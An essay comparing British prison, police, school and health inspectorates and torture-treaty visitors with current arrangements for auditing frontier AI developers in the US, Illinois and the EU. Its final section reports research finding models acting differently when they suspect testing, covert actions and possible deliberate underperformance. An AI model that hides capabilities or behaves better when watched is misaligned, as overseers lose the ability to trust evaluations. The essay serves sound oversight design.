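# What prison, police, school and health inspectorates teach about auditing AI developers

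## What is an inspectorate?

An inspectorate is a standing body that visits organisations, judges what it finds and reports the result, usually in public. Britain has had government inspectors since the 1830s, first for factories, prisons and schools, and later for police forces and hospitals. In the strict sense, an inspectorate cannot give orders to the bodies it visits, whereas a regulator may license, fine or close them. People who want outside checks on the companies that build the most capable AI systems face problems that inspectors have long worked on, such as how to gain access and how to stay independent once inside.

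### One inspection, from the gate to the report

On Monday 16 March 2026, a small advance party from HM Inspectorate of Prisons arrived at HMP Isle of Wight, a prison on two sites, Albany and Parkhurst. It held 961 men, most of them for sexual offences. The governor had at most half an hour's warning, the limit the inspectorate sets itself in its *Inspection framework* (2025).

Researchers first ran a survey. They drew a random sample from a list of prisoners in cell order, handed out 222 questionnaires with sealable envelopes, and got 205 back, a response rate of 92%, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Prisoner survey methodology, results and analyses* (2026). They size the sample for a margin of error of seven percentage points at 95% confidence, which takes roughly 165 completed questionnaires for a prison this big.

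The rest of the team came the following week. The published report, HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Isle of Wight*, names 21 people in all, including five researchers, three inspectors from Ofsted (which inspects education), one from the Care Quality Commission (which regulates health care) and one from the pharmacy regulator. Inspectors carry keys and watch how staff and prisoners deal with each other at different hours, including at night. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *How we inspect*, they also talk to prisoners, staff and outside organisations, and read the records. Where they can, they back up each finding with at least two other kinds of evidence.

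In the survey, 56% of prisoners said that drugs were easy to get, up from 29% at the previous inspection in 2022. Inspectors found insecure windows, weak gate security and too few cameras, and 9% of the prison's random drug tests had come back positive. Although 91% of prisoners said that staff had treated them well in reception, inspectors found incomplete records and staff who were unclear about their responsibilities, and they reported a risk that nobody would notice a vulnerable newcomer. They also found that men on the Albany site had seven minutes to use the lavatory at night before the system locked them in again. Some used buckets in their cells and often threw the contents out of the window.

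During the week, inspectors tell the governor what they are finding and invite him to challenge their findings with evidence. The chief inspector or a deputy joins on the penultimate day, and the team presents its grades on the last day. The grades are still provisional. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Debriefing paper for the inspection of HMP Pentonville* (2025), on a London prison, carries a notice that its assessments are "indicative only" and that the chief inspector may change them.

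Inspectors grade every prison from 1 (poor) to 4 (good) on each of four tests. Isle of Wight got a 2 each for safety, respect and purposeful activity (education, training and work), and a 3 for preparation for release. Purposeful activity and preparation for release had both been graded 1 in 2022.

Inspected prisons may correct factual errors in a draft, but the Ministry of Justice (2025) states explicitly that nobody outside the inspectorate clears the text. The report came out on 29 June, three days before the inspectorate's 14-week deadline. It raised 15 concerns, six of them priorities. Inspectors also found that the prison had dealt with seven of the 15 concerns from 2022, partly dealt with two and not dealt with six.

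The prison service submitted its action plan on 31 July. One of the priority concerns was that the service had put too little money into failing buildings. In reply, HM Prison and Probation Service's *HMP Isle of Wight* (2026) lists about £660,000 of work on the gates and an £11 million laundry. The prison will resubmit its bids for money for the roofs and the residential units, but the inspectors have no say in whether those bids succeed.

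### Inspection, audit and regulation

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, wrote in *Inspection* (2015) that inspectorates have only "the power of their voice", whereas regulators can also intervene and direct. It was comparing five inspectorates in home affairs and justice, which together cost about £35 million a year and inspected services costing about £20 billion. Prison inspectors similarly say in HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) that they can "shine a light on what needs to change" but cannot enforce it. Inspection therefore depends on whether other people are willing, and to some extent able, to reform, as the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Reforming prisons* points out.

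Somebody can still lose their job over a bad report. The National Audit Office found that the Ministry of Justice used inspection grades when it judged prison governors, and that a poor judgement could lead to the governor being replaced. But the ministry decided whether to replace the governor, and a poor judgement did not oblige it to.

The Isle of Wight report also contains a regulator's document, which shows how a regulator differs from an inspectorate. The Care Quality Commission concluded that Practice Plus Group, the company that provides health care in the prison, was failing to meet two regulations, one on governance and one on staffing. In its notice, the commission told the company that it "must" send back an account of what it would do, which made responding a legal duty. The governor was strongly expected, but not legally required, to respond to the same inspection with an action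 plan. Under protocols between the inspectorate and the bodies it visits, a prison "should" produce one.

An audit also differs from an inspection. It checks an organisation's claims or conduct against stated criteria, and is usually done by a firm that the organisation hires. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI policy could learn from audits in other fields, follows the conventional division into three types. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires does the checking. A third-party audit is done by an "ostensibly" independent body. The qualifier matters because a consultant paid by the company may be called a third party, though the payment makes it doubtful that the oversight is external.

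An auditor checks whether an organisation has met a standard, which the organisation may have set itself. Prison inspectors write their own criteria, in documents called *Expectations*, which are based on international human rights standards. They start from what happens to prisoners, and can report that a policy is bad even where staff follow it exactly. Charlie Taylor, the chief inspector at the time, did this at Isle of Wight prison when he blamed "absurd" ministry procurement rules for the long wait for new washing machines. An auditor checking compliance with those rules might have found nothing wrong.

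In practice the categories overlap. The National Audit Office is an auditor, but it answers to Parliament, and the departments it audits don't hire it. Raji and colleagues count government inspections of American nursing homes as third-party audits. A body's title is therefore a less useful guide to what it is than who pays it and what it can do when it finds something wrong.

### The four main British cases

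**HM Inspectorate of Prisons** has existed in its present form since 1982. It inspects prisons, court cells, young offender institutions and secure training centres for children in England and Wales, and immigration detention across the United Kingdom. Most prisons can expect a full inspection every two or three years, and none should wait longer than five. The inspectorate cannot compel anyone to change anything. It has around 70 staff. In the year to March 2026 it spent £6.09 million and published 84 reports, including full inspections of 40 adult prisons in England and Wales. Charlie Taylor, reappointed as chief inspector for a second term, puts the cost of a prison place at £59,000 a year, so the inspectorate costs about as much as holding 103 prisoners. His second term ran to 31 October 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Royal reappointment of Charlie Taylor as HM Chief Inspector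 of Prisons*.

**HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire and Rescue Services** dates from 1856, when the government appointed the first Inspector of Constabulary. It took on England's fire services in 2017. It inspects the 43 local police forces of England and Wales and several specialist ones, such as the British Transport Police and the National Crime Agency. The National Audit Office counted 201 full-time-equivalent staff in December 2014. The inspectorate's budget for 2014–15 rose by two-thirds, to £21.4 million, because it had begun to examine every force annually. It cannot make a chief constable act on a recommendation; in 2015 that was up to each area's elected police and crime commissioner. Its interim head from April 2026, Michelle Skeer, is a former chief constable, according to Police Professional's *Michelle Skeer appointed interim head of HMICFRS* (2026).

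**Ofsted** (the Office for Standards in Education, Children's Services and Skills) dates from 1992, though government inspectors had been visiting schools since 1839. It covers more than 20,000 state-funded schools in England, along with colleges, nurseries, children's homes and prison education. (Its three inspectors at Isle of Wight graded the provision there "requires improvement" under all five of their headings.) Ofsted cannot order a state school to do anything, and ministers decide whether to step in after a bad report. It is also the regulator for nurseries and children's homes, which need its registration to operate, and it can cancel that registration.

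**The Care Quality Commission (CQC)** regulates every service it covers and has its own inspectorate. It replaced three older bodies in 2009 and covers hospitals, general practices, dentists, care homes and home-care agencies in England, tens of thousands of services in total. None of them may lawfully operate without registering. CQC inspectors do much the same work on site as prison inspectors, and the two worked side by side at Isle of Wight, but the CQC can issue warnings, prosecute and, ultimately, cancel a registration. Ofsted and the CQC are also much larger than the prison inspectorate, each with well over a thousand staff.

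When a hospital responds to a CQC inspection, it is hard to tell whether the inspection itself or the threat of closure caused the response. The prison and police inspectorates cannot make that threat, so they give clearer evidence of what a visit and a published report can do by themselves.

### Visitors under the torture treaties

An international treaty also provides for prison inspection. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (OPCAT), which the United Nations adopted in 2002, is based on the idea that people in detention are especially vulnerable to ill-treatment and that regular visits by outsiders help to prevent it. The visits therefore take place whether or not anyone has complained.

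Under OPCAT, a UN body called the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture visits places of detention in the states that have joined. Each state must also set up or designate its own visiting bodies, which together make up its National Preventive Mechanism. The United Kingdom has designated 21 bodies, coordinated by HM Inspectorate of Prisons. The National Audit Office lists all four of the organisations above among the members.

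The treaty, OPCAT, sets minimum requirements for these preventive visiting bodies. They must have functional independence, expert staff and enough money. They choose which places to visit and whom to interview, and they may interview in private. The HM Inspectorate of Prisons framework describes the state's duty as examining the recommendations and entering into dialogue about them, so the state does not have to carry them out. British inspectorates are in roughly the same position, with very wide access but no power to give orders.

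An older European scheme, the Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), dates from 1989. It is part of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 states that also houses the European Court of Human Rights. CPT delegations visit prisons, police cells, psychiatric hospitals and immigration centres across the continent and report to the government concerned, but they cannot give orders either.

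Both schemes are useful comparisons because sovereign states are about as hard to coerce as any organisation, yet dozens of them have agreed to let outside inspectors into their cells.

### Frontier AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the company's computers adjust during training until the model can write, program or carry out long tasks. Developers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and the version they release to the public is one of many. Staff often use a new model inside the company before release, which is called internal deployment. Several developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, such as a model that gives someone real help in making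 a biological weapon or one that works against the people supposed to control it.

The case for outside checking starts with the fact that the developer currently writes the framework, runs many of the tests and decides much of what the public hears. An outsider with an ordinary account can query the released model, but cannot examine earlier checkpoints or internal deployment, or find out whether staff followed the framework when a launch date was close. A third-party assessor is any outside body that tests or audits a developer, whoever pays it.

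Hiring an auditor does not by itself solve this. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a recruitment software company that commissioned an audit and then controlled the public's access to the auditor's work. A permanent public body can also miss problems. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition software without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. An outside audit in 2018, *Gender Shades*, prompted it to start. The institute then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

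Raji and colleagues complain more broadly that AI audit policy has ignored what other fields know about designing oversight. They wrote in 2022, mostly about the United States and tools for uses such as hiring and policing, so their evidence does not directly cover frontier models. Their complaint still seems fair, and inspectorates are among the richest sources of knowledge about how to design oversight.

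Borrowing from inspectorates is difficult because AI developers differ from the institutions they inspect. The inspectors at Isle of Wight prison had buildings to walk round, 961 residents who knew what happened there at night, and a public owner that had agreed in advance to answer them. A frontier developer has offices, but its model runs in data centres that may be anywhere, and most of the people it could harm have never been near the company. Its staff are the closest equivalent to the prisoners as witnesses, but they can resign and often own shares. Anyone borrowing a feature of inspection, from the unannounced visit to the published grade, therefore has to ask whether it depends on the sector where it developed. A cell-by-cell survey obviously does. An inspectorate's freedom to write its own criteria looks easier to transfer, but it is unclear who would know enough about AI to write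 them.

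## Who audits AI developers now?

In early December 2026, most outside checking of frontier developers was voluntary, and the developers usually chose who did it. Six companies had promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Illinois had passed the first American law requiring an audit, but the requirement does not begin until 2028. The European Commission had the power to examine models itself, but had been able to enforce it for only four months.

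### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for artificial intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of checks in the two-page document. Companies should run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) and keep it from getting into other computer systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three layers and make sure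 that the company fixes any problems found. Large companies already oversee their accounts in much this way, with a finance department, internal auditors, an outside accountancy firm and an audit committee.

The auditor's job is therefore to check whether the company's controls work. None of the four layers gives an outsider the power to decide whether those controls are strict enough or whether the company should release the model at all.

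Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and doubted that outsiders could do much: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

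The September text had no dates, but officials and the companies agreed some on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

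These deadlines are in a slightly odd order, because the auditor may be in place a month before the standards are. It would then have no agreed standards to audit against in January, and if it spent the month helping to write them, it would later be checking its own work.

### Embedded evaluators and government testers

Two of the signatories have also agreed to let outside evaluators work within their companies. Anthropic announced embedded evaluators in October 2026 and OpenAI in November. Both schemes are voluntary, so each company decides whom to admit.

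Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) grew out of the "AI safety institutes" of 2023 and 2024. In 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their staff answer to a government, not to the company whose model they are testing, so they are more like prison inspectors than any auditor hired under the accord is. But they depend on the developer to give them access to the model, whereas a prison governor can't refuse to let inspectors in.

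On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for US government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order is mainly about security, and it directs agencies to develop tests of how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. It gives no role to CAISI, the government's own testing institute. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, declined to answer questions about this from Axios' *AI+ Government*.

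In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish the framework it uses for these reviews. They argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while deciding on its own rules, and that a government reviewing AI models must be open to public oversight. British prison inspectors, by comparison, publish the criteria they judge prisons by, so a governor or a prisoner's family can look them up.

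### Illinois Senate Bill 315

Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. The Senate vote was 52 to 5 and the House vote was 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The law applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The audit and most of the other heavy duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, must also have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's and New York's frontier AI laws use the same two thresholds but don't require an audit. Because the computing threshold doesn't measure ability, a company that learned to train an equally capable model with less computing could stay below it.

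At the centre of the law is the safety framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, every large frontier developer has to draw one up, post it on its website and follow it, starting on 1 January 2028. The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three kinds of incident count:

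- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The developer decides for itself when a model poses such a risk and what to do about it. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

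A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but no payment may depend on the result.

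Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. It is not obvious what those are for frontier AI. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, recognises only one general framework for managing AI risk, a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

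It is also unclear who will do the work. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, spoke of a "robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and of large accounting firms able to do it, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises developers, expects a shortage of auditors at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit or may be too close to the companies. Legislators moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, and they clarified the auditor's qualifications after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others.

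**Access and the report.** The developer must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the law. It may also impose security rules, for example that the auditor reads documents only on the premises and takes no notes. The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of each material deviation and advice on how to improve;
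- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority;
- the methods used, the information reviewed, the people who took part and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs it.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the Act the audit covers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* read it as covering only the section on safety frameworks, while Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins read it as covering the whole Act. The Act also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and to send it a summary, usually every quarter, of the risks from using their own models internally. On the narrow reading, no auditor has to check whether a company left an incident out.

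**Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer itself may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also receive a redacted copy. DLA Piper points out that no provision explicitly entitles them to the unredacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

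So the audit's full findings may never leave the company. The developer also has a reason to redact heavily, because regulators could use the report to guide their investigations and it could become evidence in lawsuits. Another law firm, Cooley, points out this risk to clients.

**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include not having the audit done, making false statements and breaking one's own framework. For any company that must be audited, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. The publicity of a lawsuit may well worry these companies more than the penalty.

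The law also protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. If auditors see only what the company shows them, these employees may be the state's best independent source of information.

The federal administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers and could still obstruct Illinois's audit requirement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the requirement may make Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than California or New York, but that it is far from clear a challenge will come. Illinois also lets a developer follow a federal regime instead, if the state agency has found that regime at least substantially equivalent and it includes independent third-party audits. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it imposes no requirements on anyone.

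### California and Virginia

California's legislators have concentrated on the auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the term several American bills use for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither measure requires developers to hire an auditor, though Illinois currently requires some developers to do so.

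Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 requires the legislature's technology commission to study a licensing system for auditors and recommend legislation, which Transparency Coalition expects legislators to take up in early 2027. (DLA Piper cites a Virginia law requiring such a study as SB 384.) A licence goes further than a place on a register if the state tests competence before granting it and can revoke it after bad work. Virginia has not yet settled whether its licences would work this way.

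### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on any of this. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the U.S. House of Representatives released *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). Under it, large developers would hire auditors licensed and supervised by the federal government. The auditor would check the developer's compliance and assess whether its safety framework, governance and monitoring are adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

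Assessing adequacy matters because a company in Illinois could get a clean report by strictly following a weak framework. Under the House draft, an auditor could criticize the framework itself, just as prison inspectors can fault a policy. The hard part would be deciding what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, and an auditor would need either a public standard or a lot of confidence in their own judgment.

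On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a competing proposal. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

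A licensing office for auditors would take time to set up, and a strict test might exclude half of the few people able to evaluate a frontier model. But without licensing, a developer could hire a friendly firm that knows little about AI, and nobody would have the job of stopping it.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents obtained from the company are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access to the model through the company's usual technical interface or by other means, including the source code. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,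 whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

Under the EU AI Act, a public body, the European Commission, chooses the assessor and can punish a company that refuses the assessor access. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is little or no record of how it uses them. Unlike prison inspectors, who visit every prison in turn, the Commission evaluates a model when it has a reason to.

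### How much an audit can establish

Two audits with the same name may deserve very different amounts of trust. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The levels differ in how deeply auditors can investigate and how much they have to take on the company's word.

At Level 1, outsiders examine one system for a limited time and with limited access. This is roughly what evaluators already do when a developer invites them to test a new model. At Levels 2 and 3, auditors get progressively more access to non-public information and rely less on what the company chooses to tell them. Level 4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditors. It would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. Brundage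 and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

An Illinois audit covers the company's controls as well as its models, but it happens once a year and relies on material the developer supplies under its own security rules. It probably ranks closer to the bottom of the scale than the top. Embedded evaluators could rank higher because they are present on ordinary days, but that depends on the terms each company grants.

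Even an assessor with access to all of a developer's documents could run a test that fails to detect a dangerous ability. Researchers still find it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). They also disagree about which risks matter most and how people will use a model once it is released.

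The levels do not depend on who selects the auditor. A firm the developer hired could in principle reach Level 4, and a government inspector with a badly written mandate could be limited to Level 1.

### The accountant and the inspector

Auditors range from accountancy firms, which a company hires to check its books, to public inspectorates, which the company did not choose and cannot dismiss. The table starts with the arrangements most like an accountancy firm's. It leaves out Virginia, which has only ordered a study, and the leaked Anthropic draft, which Anthropic says it will revise.

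| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor checks | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Whether internal controls work | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | What the two sides agree | No |
| California | The client, from a state register | What the client orders | No, but auditors must register |
| Illinois | The developer, within rules on competence and independence | Compliance with the developer's framework, perhaps with the whole Act | Yes, from 2028 |
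| House discussion draft | The developer, among licensed auditors | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| British and American institutes | The government | What the institute decides to test | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Compliance and EU-wide risks | Yes, when the Commission decides to evaluate |

The government institutes are hard to classify because they are as independent as an inspectorate but need a developer's invitation, whereas an accountancy firm at least has a contract. Illinois makes audits compulsory, but its system is also less like an inspectorate than that suggests, because the state neither picks the auditor nor sees the full report.

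The best argument for the accountancy model is that it can start now. The accord needed no legislation, so the companies can have auditors at work while Congress is still debating. Private firms can pay what AI specialists earn elsewhere, and a developer may show more to auditors bound by confidentiality than to officials. Good firms also have a reputation to protect. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the energy company's fraud came out.

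Accountants do not rely on reputation alone, however. In 2002, after Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. People who sell audits want something similar for AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and her headline calls this a "giant loophole" in the White House accord. An employee of another audit firm argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market also stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms stand to gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but the argument is right, because without such rules a developer that only wants a certificate will buy the cheapest one. The House draft, with its licensed auditors, is therefore the strongest version of the accountancy model, ahead of the accord.

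The same collapse is also an argument for an inspectorate, because Arthur Andersen was punished only after Enron's investors had lost their money. For the kinds of harm that the Illinois law lists, punishing an auditor afterwards would be too late. There are also very few frontier developers, so an audit firm that loses one as a client may lose a large part of its business, and both sides know this. An inspectorate has no clients to lose. The same team could visit every developer, judge them all by the same criteria and tell the public which was the worst. Seven auditors bound by separate confidentiality agreements could not do that. An inspectorate would not have to be large by government standards. HM Inspectorate of Prisons has around 70 staff and far more prisons to visit than there are frontier developers. But it does not have to recruit people who could take a salary from OpenAI instead,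 as an AI inspectorate would.

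## How do inspectors get in?

Inspectors usually have a right of entry because the state already has power over the institution. It owns the prisons, pays for the police and most schools, and licenses private clinics. Governments that join certain treaties also agree in advance to admit outsiders to their prisons. For now, almost everyone who examines a frontier AI model from outside has access because the developer invited them.

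### Prisons

Section 5A of the Prison Act 1952, which Parliament added in 1982, requires the chief inspector to inspect prisons in England and Wales and report to the minister on conditions and the treatment of prisoners. It gives the inspector no right to enter a prison, copy its records or interview anyone in private, and it doesn't make obstructing an inspector an offence. The volunteers on each prison's Independent Monitoring Board have stronger powers on paper. The Prison Rules 1999 allow them to go anywhere in the prison at any time, see its records and interview any prisoner out of the sight and hearing of officers.

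The gap rarely matters, because governors work for the ministry or for a company under contract to it, and the ministry accepts inspection. A governor who turned inspectors away would be defying their employer. If a minister told governors to keep inspectors out, the chief inspector could argue in court that a duty to inspect a prison implies a right to enter it. The chief inspector would probably win, though perhaps not in time for the inspection. The government tried to add the missing powers through its Prisons and Courts Bill of 2017, but the bill fell when Theresa May called an early election.

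### Police forces and state schools

Police inspectors have stronger powers. Under the Police Act 1996, as amended in 2017, an inspector can serve a notice demanding documents, information or access to police premises. Inspectors can also demand information from a force's private contractors, so a force can't put its records out of reach by outsourcing the work. If the recipient refuses, the inspector can refer the matter to the High Court, which may treat the refusal as contempt of court.

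Ofsted's powers over schools come from the Education Act 2005. Its inspectors may enter a school at all reasonable times and copy any record or document they think relevant. Anyone who deliberately obstructs them commits an offence and can be fined up to £2,500. The same rules cover academies, the state-funded schools that charitable trusts run instead of local councils.

### Private hospitals

The state can inspect premises that it neither owns nor pays for, such as a private hospital, by requiring the operator to register. Under the Health and Social Care Act 2008, running a hospital or care home in England without registering with the CQC is a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison. Registered companies have to accept inspectors. Inspectors may enter whenever they think it necessary, copy or remove documents, examine the contents of computers, and privately interview managers, staff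 and any patient who agrees.

Obstructing a CQC inspector without a reasonable excuse carries the same £2,500 fine as obstructing one from Ofsted. The fine is too small to deter a hospital group, which lets inspectors in because the CQC can cancel its registration.

Staff who talk to inspectors also have some legal protection. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers who report wrongdoing to certain official bodies, including the CQC and Ofsted, and an employer that sacks a worker for doing so may have to pay compensation. But the Act doesn't protect prisoners from retaliation by officers, who control their cells, visits and post.

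### Entry by treaty

Article 21 of the torture-prevention treaty OPCAT forbids officials to punish anyone for what they tell a national visiting body, "whether true or false". The last words matter because a prisoner who had to prove a complaint before being protected would be unwise to make one. Article 15 extends the same protection to people who speak to the UN subcommittee. The Prison Act has no equivalent protection.

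A state that joins OPCAT consents in advance to every later visit. Under article 14, the subcommittee gets unrestricted access to all places of detention and to information about the people in them, and it may interview anyone it chooses without witnesses present. A government can object to a particular visit only for urgent and compelling reasons, such as national defence or serious disorder in the place to be visited, and only for as long as the problem lasts. Declaring a state of emergency isn't enough. The European committee, the CPT, has similar rights, but governments may ask it to postpone a visit on slightly wider grounds, including an urgent police interrogation already under way.

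If a government keeps the UN subcommittee out anyway, the subcommittee can do little except leave and tell the world why. It suspended four visits between 2014 and 2022:

- **Azerbaijan, September 2014.** Officials kept the delegation out of several places and prevented it from finishing its work in others. The subcommittee returned in April 2015 and got the access it wanted.
- **Ukraine, May 2016.** The security service refused entry to places where the delegation suspected that it was holding people. The visit resumed that September.
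- **Rwanda, October 2017.** The delegation met obstruction at some places of detention, could not keep certain interviews confidential and feared reprisals against people who had spoken to it. The subcommittee ended the visit for good in 2018.
- **Australia, October 2022.** New South Wales refused entry to its detention facilities, and Queensland kept the delegation out of mental health wards. The subcommittee ended this visit too, in February 2023.

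Two of the four governments gave way, which is a reasonable result for a body that cannot impose sanctions, but four cases are too few to show what made the difference. Australia did not give way, though it was the only one of the four with a long democratic record. Its federal government had ratified the treaty, but the states run the prisons, and New South Wales had not signed anything. Similarly, an AI developer's chief executive may promise access to records that a cloud company or contractor holds, so an access agreement should bind whoever holds the records.

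### Layers of access to a model

An inspector who gets into a prison can open a cell door and look. Getting into an AI company's offices isn't enough to examine its model, because what an inspector can learn about the model depends on which systems the company lets them use.

An outsider with an ordinary account can type requests into the public interface and read the replies, which evaluators call black-box testing. This shows how the product behaves, but not what the model could do for somebody who got round its safeguards. To find that out, evaluators need a version that also answers harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside biology and cybersecurity testers access to models both with and without safeguards. By default, though, the company shared only models that were public or ready for release, and it gave deeper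 access when it thought an evaluation required it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator who can read this raw "chain of thought" may catch a model deliberately underperforming. Being able to edit it is even more useful. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI on an experiment with the company's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that nobody could run this experiment through a public interface.

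White-box access means access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Anthropic studied the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, without writing so, at a rate of 6.5%. The model wrote down such suspicions at a rate of only 0.8%. An evaluator reading only the text would have missed most of these cases.

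If a finished model deceives people, an evaluator can use earlier checkpoints to find out when that began, and the training data may show what rewarded it. Records of internal deployment show what a model did when staff gave it real work.

Access is of little use to an evaluator who lacks the computers, expertise or time to test a model. OpenAI ran an experiment to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It asked outsiders to review the experiment rather than repeat it, because few organisations other than the big developers have the computers and expertise for such work. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that Apollo Research, METR and even CAISI, the US government's testing institute, lack both the time and the access to test models rigorously.

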